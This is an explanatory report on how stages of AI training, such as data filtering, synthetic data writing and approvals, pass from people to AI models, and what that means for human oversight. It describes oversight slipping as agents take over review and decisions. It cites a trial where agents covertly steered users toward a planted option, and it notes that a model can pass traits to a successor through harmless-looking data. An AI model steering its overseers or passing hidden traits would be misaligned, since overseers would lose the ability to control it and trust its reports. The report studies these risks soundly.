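# The order in which stages of AI training are handed over to AI models

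## The stages of training a model and what counts as handing one over

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Building one takes many steps, from gathering the text to releasing the finished system, which together form the training pipeline. People once did nearly all the skilled work in it. They picked the data, wrote and graded example answers, tested the result, tuned the design and decided what to try next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it now delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

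A handover happens when a model takes on work in some stage of the pipeline that people did before or would otherwise have to do. Some stages passed to models years before others. It is useful to know whether they go in a consistent order, because some stages matter more than others for oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the process of AI research and development (R&D) and exercising informed control over it. A company gives up some oversight when its engineers stop typing code, and a good deal more when its managers stop deciding which models to release.

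### From web text to release

A developer building a new language model starts with raw text from billions of web pages, much of it spam, menus, duplicates and gibberish. The first step is *filtering*, which means choosing the pages that are good enough to learn from. Where good pages are scarce, the developer uses *data writing*, in which an existing model writes new text or rewrites old text. The resulting text is called synthetic data, and worked solutions to mathematics problems are a typical example.

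*Pretraining* comes next. For weeks or months, thousands of chips run a procedure that has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. People never did this arithmetic themselves, so they could not hand it over. The human job is to watch the run for signs of failure and intervene, which according to Chan and colleagues takes rules of thumb and improvised fixes.

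A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training with rewards* fixes this. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a person, from another model (AI feedback) or from an ordinary program (a verifiable reward), such as a unit test that checks whether code does what it should. The next stages are *red-teaming*, in which testers look for faults by trying to make the model misbehave, and *evaluation*, in which they measure what it can do and how it behaves.

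Other work goes on around this sequence. *Design search* settles the model's architecture (how its parts connect) and its hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment during training). Somebody has to write the *research code* that all the stages run on. A developer also has to make a *choice of experiments*, because it can test only a fraction of its ideas. The work needs *approval to train or release* at least twice, before the expensive pretraining run and before the public gets access.

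Real training work doesn't always fit neatly into stages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considered sorting research work by training stage but decided against it, because some tasks, like writing code for experiments, turn up in several stages and others fit none of them well. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, which the glossary site Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run category includes watching training runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the released model available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the halves at very different times, which is sensible for tracking automation. A list of stages suits a history better, since developers tend to publish their methods stage by stage, such as a new filter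 or a new source of rewards. The stages overlap somewhat, especially in research code, which is used in all the others.

### Execution, review and decision

A stage of training can be described as "handed over" while people keep very different amounts of control over it. Suppose a developer announces that models now filter its data. A model might score every page while engineers read samples of the results and set the cut-off. A second model might read the samples instead. Or a model might pick the cut-off itself, and the engineers might hear about it afterwards.

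Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, offer a way to keep them apart. The authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and "Handoff" is their name for the whole process by which companies delegate AI R&D to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They divide it into three components:

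- Execution is doing the work. Their examples include writing research code, generating and filtering pretraining data, and supplying the reward signal in post-training.
- Review is checking the work. It includes monitoring agents for harmful behaviour as well as judging the quality of their goals, plans and results.
- Decision has two halves. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the choice were wrong, such as a costly pretraining run, a release, or a loosening of the watch on other agents.

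On their reading of the public evidence, the leading companies have handed over nearly all execution, are rapidly handing over review, and have handed over decisions the least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) supports the last point. At OpenAI, people still choose what the research should focus on and which ideas and findings to follow up, and they make the final decision on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

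The components are harder to separate in practice. In the evaluation of the imaginary model, for example, one model writes and runs the test questions, another summarises the transcripts, and a safety committee reads the summary and approves the release. The committee still decides whether to release the model, but it relies on a summary that no person wrote. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which the experimenters covertly gave AI agents an option to favour, and the people using those agents chose that option 86% of the time. A human signature is therefore weak evidence of a human decision. It does show that people could have refused, and it is often the only part of the process that an outsider can check.

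### How far a handover has gone

Automation also comes in degrees, which Epoch AI rates from 0 to 5 for each of its tasks. Later writers, including Pistillo and colleagues, call these steps automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The table paraphrases the rubric and applies it to one task, watching a pretraining run. The examples in the right-hand column are invented and are not Epoch AI's ratings.

| Level | What the AI does | Watching a pretraining run at this level |
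|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | An engineer watches the error curve and restarts the run by hand when it fails |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with look-ups, ideas or wording, without changing who does the work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the night's logs; the engineer finds the fault and repairs it |
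| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | A model traces a sudden jump in error and drafts two repairs; the engineer picks one and applies it |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, a model finds the fault and prepares the repair; the engineer approves it |
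| AL5, autonomous | Works from end to end with little or no human involvement | A model repairs and restarts the run; the engineer may read about it in a log |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and two careful people could easily disagree about whether a task is at AL3 or AL4. More fundamentally, the scale combines execution, review and decision in one number. People make the decisions at AL3, approve the output at AL4 and do almost nothing at AL5, and there is no level for a task that one model does, a second model checks and a person signs off on.

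That affects how to read the best-known figure on the scale, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure to mean that high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, are increasingly passing to agents. The rubric does not support this, because a person still approves the output at AL4. In a footnote, they make the weaker claim that people plausibly no longer make the granular decisions on the way to a goal. Their warning about averages is better supported. People may stay marginally involved in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research, and a company-wide percentage would hide this.

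### Three dates for each stage

Three dates describe the handover of a stage to AI models. The first demonstration is the first published result showing that a model can do the stage's work. First production use is the first documented use of a model for that stage in building a leading developer's released model. Majority use is the date by which models did most of the stage's work at a leading developer, if that has been documented. These dates cover only who does the work. Who reviews it and who makes the decisions often change later.

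The dates can be years apart, as they are for writing code. In July 2021 OpenAI published Codex, a language model trained on code, which solved over a quarter of a set of short Python problems at the first attempt. This could reasonably count as the first demonstration, although short exercises are very different from the code that trains a model. Production use had begun by August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and studied how its staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues report, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Because these events span five years, any single date for the handover of coding needs to specify which event it marks.

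A demonstration also doesn't guarantee that the other dates will follow. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A company can know about that result and still have its own researchers choose which ideas to pursue.

### Two boundary cases

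Early filters and design searches often relied on systems much narrower than ChatGPT. A small classifier, for example, learns from pages that people have labelled good or bad, then scores billions of others, and can do nothing else. It still counts as a model because it learned its rule from examples and because people would otherwise have had to read the pages or write the rule themselves. A search algorithm that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next network design to test also counts, even if it involves no training of its own, because it picks candidates that an engineer would otherwise have picked. A blocklist of banned words and a program that works through every setting on an engineer's list do not count, because a person has already made the choices.

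The line is somewhat arbitrary, so the dates for such narrow models should be labeled separately from the dates for general-purpose models, which can write, code and reason about many subjects. Without the label, it would look as if AI researchers had handed design search to a general-purpose model, when the model that took it over could only compare designs.

The other awkward case is work on a scale that people never attempted. No developer ever hired enough readers to grade the whole web, so it is unclear in what sense developers handed that reading over. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objected to measuring "fraction of work done by AIs" at all, because having AIs changes what work a company does. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes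 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person some 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. At such volumes, the human share of almost any work is close to zero.

Such work counts as handed over if the pipeline needs the result and people would otherwise have to produce it, even if by a cruder method or in smaller amounts. Filtering meets this test because some person or program has to decide which pages go in. Majority use is better judged by whether models decide most of what a stage delivers, such as which pages stay in the training set, than by sheer volume. If volume counted, every stage would reach majority use on the day a model first touched it. This approach still assumes that the stages themselves will continue to exist. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress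 in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture that progress.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Nearly everything known about handovers inside the leading companies comes from the companies themselves. Pistillo and colleagues complain that the companies disclose it voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics, and the two fullest sets of figures support this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers agent usage relative to labour costs, researchers' time, lines of code changed and experiments. Pistillo and colleagues note that it sorts its agents' success rates by the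 same task taxonomy that Anthropic uses but gives no automation levels, so it isn't possible to compare how much the two companies have handed over.

Another weakness of the ratings is that Claude models reportedly produced them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that Claude studied how Anthropic carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic did publish its methods so that other developers could apply them. That is more than most developers have done.

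Outside checks are few, and companies control which evidence from them is published. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its top-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. That motive is understandable, and it means companies often have the most reason to withhold the details that are most useful for dating a handover. Public benchmarks fill little of this gap. Chan and colleagues observe that the benchmarks mainly test software engineering and put much less weight on generating and ranking research ideas, and that a high score does not translate directly into work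 done in a real company.

For these reasons, a date of first production use is the latest date that use could have begun, and a company that publishes little may have started well before it. A blank under majority use means only that nobody has published a figure, and models may already be doing most of the work.

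## Filtering the training data

Filtering comes near the start of the pipeline, and developers handed it to models early. The raw text usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the public web. Companies rarely publish how they filter it, so the best worked example is an open one, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). It started with every Common Crawl page from before 2023, about 200 billion documents. A program stripped out the HTML, leaving 240 trillion tokens of text. Simple rules removed foreign-language pages, repetitive pages and obvious spam, and another program removed near-duplicates. A small model then scored each remaining page for quality, and the researchers kept the top 10%. This left 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the original text.

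*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a small sample of text remained after these steps. The rules left 13%, and deduplication and the quality model cut that to 2.1%. The rules removed most of the text, but one of them is a small model that predicts a page's language, and it removes 72% of the text on its own.

### From rules to learned scores

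Google filtered its C4 corpus (2019) with a short set of simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped very short pages, pages with curly brackets (a sign of computer code), and pages with any word from a public list of obscenities. People had made every choice in advance, except those made by an off-the-shelf language detector, so very little of the filtering was handed over to AI.

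CCNet, which researchers at Facebook released later that year, used a model to do the scoring. They trained a simple language model on Wikipedia to predict each word from the few words before it, then measured its perplexity on every web page. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 100 means that, on average, predicting the next word was as hard as choosing among 100 equally likely words. Pages that read like Wikipedia got low values. CCNet sorted the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity, and users could keep the group with the lowest values.

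OpenAI went further with GPT-3 in 2020. Its researchers trained a classifier to tell a trusted collection from random Common Crawl pages. The collection held Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Each page got a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how much it resembled the trusted text. The researchers then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. In the version they used, which starts at zero, the chance of a draw above *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. A page therefore survived with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹:

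- a score of 0.9 gives 1.1⁻⁹, or about 42%
- a score of 0.5 gives 1.5⁻⁹, or about 2.6%
- a score of 0.1 gives 1.9⁻⁹, or about 0.3%

The researchers wanted to keep some text that looked unlike the trusted collection, so they didn't use a fixed cut-off, which would have removed all of it. The Common Crawl text shrank from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Deduplication removed only about a tenth of the text the classifier had kept, so nearly all of the reduction came from the classifier.

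### Large models label, small models sort

GPT-3's classifier could only recognise pages that resembled its examples, so nobody could ask it for pages that would help a schoolchild learn. A large chat model can follow such an instruction, but running it on the whole web takes far too much computation. For each token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or weight, when reading and about six when training. A model with 70 billion parameters would need some 2 × 10²⁴ operations to read 15 trillion tokens, nearly three times what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text.

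Developers get around this by having the large model grade a sample and training a small model to imitate the grades. Microsoft did this in June 2023 for phi-1, a small coding model, using GPT-4 to grade about 100,000 code files. Meta did it for Llama 3 in April 2024. Its staff wrote a description of good data, Llama 3's predecessor, Llama 2, judged whether sample pages met it, and a much smaller model learned from those judgments and scored the rest.

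Meta didn't publish the number of labels or the gain. The AI company Hugging Face published both for FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus it released a few weeks later. Llama 3 graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face trained a small regression model on the grades and kept every page that it scored 3 or higher, which removed about 92% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the remaining pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 33% for the same model trained on the larger corpus. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens this way takes about 6,000 hours on one H100, a leading AI chip, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

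This method is now routine. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones. Its developers had a 24-billion-parameter model grade a sample of pages on the same 0 to 5 scale and a small model score the rest. They had a model rewrite pages that scored slightly too low.

### Why a simple classifier won

Li and colleagues also tested whether a more capable judge picks better data. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the filter. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

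| Filter | How it scores a page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | No quality score | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | Asks a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Measures how well a small language model predicts the page | 29.0 |
| fastText | Adds up learned values for words and word pairs | 30.2 |

FastText, the crudest of the three models, performed best. It ignores almost all word order beyond neighbouring words, and it runs on ordinary processors. The margins are small, and the researchers concede that they could not properly measure how much results vary from run to run. Still, there is no sign here that the judge requiring more compute filtered the data better.

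The choice of examples seems to matter more than the choice of classifier. The winning classifier's examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a collection of instructions and answers, mostly written by GPT-4. When Li and colleagues replaced these with something close to GPT-3's trusted collection, the score of a larger model trained on the filtered data fell from 41.0 to 37.5. With Wikipedia alone, it fell to 35.7. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) supports this interpretation, since in its tests a word-prediction model like CCNet's beat fastText when both were trained on the same data.

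A stage that has to process trillions of tokens goes to the cheapest model that does it well enough. The expensive model does the work that happens once, such as grading a sample or supplying the examples. Filtering was handed over so early because it did not need models that could reason or follow instructions, so the date of that handover is poor evidence of when models became capable of more demanding work.

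Li and colleagues found that human ratings of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data. They instead trained a small model on each candidate corpus and compared the test scores. The small models' rankings were close to those from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Researchers can therefore check a filter without training a large model, but they judge it by a small model's benchmark scores instead of by reading the text.

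### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter training data to keep a model from learning about dangerous topics. They usually deal with these topics at the end, by training the finished model to refuse, but anyone who can download the weights can undo that with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried filtering the knowledge out of the training data instead. It tested this on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

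EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered the data in two steps. First, Llama 3.3 extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents. The final list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI. Any page with two or more of these terms then went to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which decided whether to remove it. Over 90% of pages passed the word list, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. Because a model wrote the word list, even the crude first step was partly handed over to AI.

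The word list was also too broad. It flagged 9.36% of the documents for the last phase of training, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. The researchers trained some models on data filtered with both the word list and the classifier, and others on data filtered with the word list alone, accepting that the second method would also remove a good deal of harmless biology.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But a filtered model could still use the dangerous information when a passage containing it appeared in the prompt. A second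 defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together. That matters for agents that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model.

Anthropic has tried filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The resulting model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, and it kept its useful abilities. The effect is modest, but finer filtering may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment that removed individual tokens instead of whole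 documents, with medicine as the test subject. Filtering reduced a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and the effect was greater in larger models.

### What the companies disclose

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content without giving precise details. Not much has changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions "rigorous filtering" and "safety classifiers" that help to keep out harmful material, and the GPT-5.6 card repeats the paragraph. OpenAI was slightly more specific in the earlier GPT-5 card, where it named its Moderation API, a tool for flagging harmful text, as one of the filters.

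European rules have led developers to disclose a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) confirms that the model was trained partly on Common Crawl. It lists keyword rules, matching against known illegal files and "model-based classifiers" among the measures that OpenAI may use to remove illegal content. The equivalent document for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that automatic filters cover much but not all of its training data and that staff regularly spot-check the data.

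Pistillo and colleagues cite the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 cards as evidence that agents now do nearly all execution, including filtering. The data section of the GPT-5.5 card shows only that classifiers screen the text, which was already true of GPT-3. It doesn't specify whether an agent designed or ran the filter. The Claude Opus 4.6 card refers to "several" filtering methods, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Agents may well do this work by now, but these documents are not good evidence of it.

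### What the filter throws away

A filter's biases carry over to the corpus, and from there to the model. GPT-3's filter favoured text that resembled what Reddit users had upvoted in the 2010s. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that C4's list of obscenities disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a fastText classifier built like the winner in DataComp-LM and found that it gave low scores to news articles, apparently because they are not written as questions and answers. This bias was an unintended result of the choice of examples used to train the classifier.

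Mistakes like this are easy to miss because nobody reads the discarded 98%. A reviewer who samples the finished corpus sees clean text and can't tell that news stories are missing. Benchmarks reveal a gap only if they test for it. The remaining text can also mislead a reviewer, because a model can pass some of its traits to a successor through data that looks harmless.

Discarding so much may also be a waste. Mohri and colleagues took a pool of 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of increasing size on each for as long as it helped. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with about 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool. Even adding pages with their words in random order improved the larger models, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. By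 extrapolation, not filtering might become the best policy for the full 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations. That is more than a million times the computation used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the largest pool in the experiments held only 10 billion tokens, so the figure is a guess. If it is roughly right, developers will one day drop the quality filtering they handed to models, though safety filters would still have a purpose.

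### Dates of the handover

| | Narrow models | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2019, CCNet's perplexity scores | June 2023, GPT-4's grades for phi-1 |
| First production use | 2020, GPT-3's classifier | April 2024, Llama 2's labels for Llama 3 |
| Majority use | 2020, for GPT-3's Common Crawl text | No published figure |

As far as the public record shows, people still decide what counts as good text, which subjects to keep out and where to set the cut-off.

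## Writing synthetic training data

A filter can only select from pages that already exist. The web has plenty of news and product descriptions, fewer worked solutions to mathematics problems, and almost no records of an assistant changing a flight booking step by step. Developers used to pay people to write such examples and now have models write most of them. Models first took over writing the instructions and answers for post-training, in 2022 and 2023, and soon also began to write text for pretraining.

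### Instructions from a few examples

A model can write most of its own instruction data, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed with GPT-3. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. These formed a pool, which grew in a loop:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, usually six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
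2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with only a few possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes an example input and then the output. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and writes an input to match. Otherwise the examples come out lopsided: asked for sentences with or without grammar mistakes, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct ones.
4. Simple rules discard malformed examples and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool.

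The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a sensible task, but only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written examples, scored 40.8. Without this training, GPT-3 mostly rambled and didn't know when to stop, so the data probably taught it more about how to answer a request than about facts, which would explain why the many wrong answers did little harm.

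NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) described a much larger version of the process. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, proposed topics, wrote questions about them, and then made the questions more specific because the first versions were too short. A separate model scored the answers for helpfulness. Answers to the synthetic questions scored higher than answers to real users' questions. NVIDIA took this as a sign that the real questions were harder, so it added some to the synthetic ones.

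### Textbooks written by a model

Microsoft's phi models brought the idea to pretraining. For phi-1, in June 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, plus a smaller set of exercises with solutions. The researchers varied the topic and type of reader specified in each prompt, because a model given the same request repeatedly writes much the same text. Phi-1 had only 1.3 billion parameters, but it solved about half of a set of short Python problems, compared with over a quarter for Codex.

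By the release of phi-4 in December 2024, Microsoft had added automatic checks. A model answered each generated question several times. Microsoft dropped the question if every answer agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers varied widely, because it was too hard or too vague. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, though, since a model can make the same mistake every time. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) notes that phi-4's developers acknowledged weak factual grounding and a higher risk of made-up facts.

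### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing reduces this risk by giving the model a source to work from. In January 2024 researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University published WRAP, a method in which a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in several styles, including simple English, Wikipedia-like prose, and questions with answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained models on a mixture of rewritten and original pages, and reported that this was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

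NVIDIA scaled this up for its Nemotron-CC corpus later that year. The corpus's five prompts ask for question-and-answer pairs, a textbook-like passage, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, or a list of key facts (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied the same prompts to pages just below the top quality grade and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also had a model translate foreign-language pages into English. The team noticed only after training had begun that its quality filters were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk.

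Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, rephrased training text for Kimi K2 (July 2025) to avoid repeating it. Good text is scarce, and a model trained on the same page ten times starts to memorise the wording. Moonshot's pipeline split long documents into chunks, rewrote each chunk using the preceding text as context, and checked against the original that the meaning had not changed. In a test on factual questions, ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy, ten passes over one rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. Moonshot rewrote each source at most twice for the real training run.

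### Tasks and environments for agents

Agents also need environments to practise in. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had a model invent over 20,000 more. Models then created agents with different sets of tools and wrote tasks for them, with criteria for success for each task. In every practice session, one model played the user, a simulator supplied the tools' responses, and a judge model compared the outcome with the criteria. Only successful sessions went into the training data. For coding tasks, Moonshot also used real software, where a faulty solution is less likely to pass than in a simulator.

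DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. To create a trip-planning task, for example, an agent works through these steps:

1. It gathers information about hotels, sights and prices and stores it in a database.
2. It writes small programs, or tools, for looking things up in the database.
3. It writes a task, a solution and a program that checks the solution. The solution may use the tools but may not read the database directly.
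4. It revises the solution or the checker until the solution passes. Then it makes the task harder, adding tools if necessary.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The checkers later supplied the reward in training. A checker is more consistent than a judge model, but the same agent wrote the task, the solution and the checker, so one misunderstanding could affect all three.

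By 2026, agent data had spread to pretraining. NVIDIA (2026) lists 26.2 billion tokens of synthetic tool-calling data among the pretraining sets for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For post-training, other models and agents supplied solutions and records of completed tasks, which NVIDIA checked with compilers and numerical tests where it could.

### How much of the data is synthetic

In the best-known case, Nemotron-4 340B, models wrote over 98% of the data for alignment, NVIDIA's term for teaching the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People supplied about 20,000 examples, half to show the model how to answer and half to train the model that scored its answers. The 98% excludes pretraining, for which NVIDIA used 9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, news, papers, books and code.

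Shares for pretraining are lower and harder to determine. Microsoft reported that 40% of the training tokens for phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, were synthetic and another 15% were web pages rewritten by models. In Nemotron-CC, synthetic text made up 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or about 30%.

The synthetic share of a large 2026 model's training data is hard to determine, even for a company as open as NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines filtered and synthetic web text in one figure, about 49% of tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. The documentation also lists the synthetic pretraining sets. Those with a stated size add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 11% of the 14.8 trillion in all the training data. The 1.6 trillion includes some text that a model only cleaned up or translated. But about twenty sets have no stated size,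 probably including the 2.1 trillion tokens made for Nemotron 3 Nano, so the true share is likely well above 11%.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, give token counts for every source in their 27-trillion-token training run and complain that most developers publish little more than a total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable breakdown for their leading models.

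### Does it help, and in what mixture?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Given enough data, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same accuracy at predicting unseen text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up, and textbook-style text alone did noticeably worse than web text. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from a clean-up that an ordinary filter would have done with much less computation.

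Niklaus and colleagues compared synthetic text with a stronger baseline, DataComp-LM's filtered corpus. They had a 1-billion-parameter model rewrite good web pages in four formats, then trained a slightly larger model on each version. They averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks, and the one trained on the filtered corpus scored 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half original web text |
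|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture beat both the filtered corpus and the same rewritten pages alone. When the researchers varied the proportions, results were best at 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. But Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues mostly asked it questions, and training on text in the form of questions or tables helps a model answer them. Rewriting pages as tables raised scores on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered them on a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that looks more like the test.

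The same doubt applies to NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Adding synthetic questions late in the training of a related model raised its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. NVIDIA based the questions on the training portions of public benchmarks. It kept the test portions out, but the gain may still overstate how much the model learned about science.

Larger models do not seem to write better pretraining text. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, data from a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.31, against 14.76 for data from a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family. Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit above about 8 billion parameters. Variety in the text mattered more than the size of the model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with identical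 text. SmolLM2, an open model of the same size, left about a third of its solutions incomplete and still produced better training data. As with filtering, a small model is good enough for most of the work.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models do better with a higher share of synthetic data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) likewise found that larger models tolerate about twice the share that smaller ones do. Kang and colleagues saw a slight trend in the opposite direction. None of these experiments went beyond 12 billion parameters, so they offer little guidance for the largest models.

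A few researchers have stopped using web text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus meant to replace the separate stages of training with a single one. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions without post-training, whereas the same model trained on web text needed post-training and still scored more than ten points lower. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH as ordinary pretraining data, it scored 10.03, well below the filtered web corpus. SYNTH may therefore work well for small question-answering models but not as a general replacement for web text.

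### Model collapse

If each model learns from the previous model's output, errors can build up over the generations, an effect known as model collapse. A normal distribution (a bell curve) can illustrate it. First, 100 numbers are drawn from the distribution, and a new normal distribution is fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The next 100 numbers are drawn from the new distribution, and the process repeats, so each fitted distribution corresponds to a model trained on the previous model's output.

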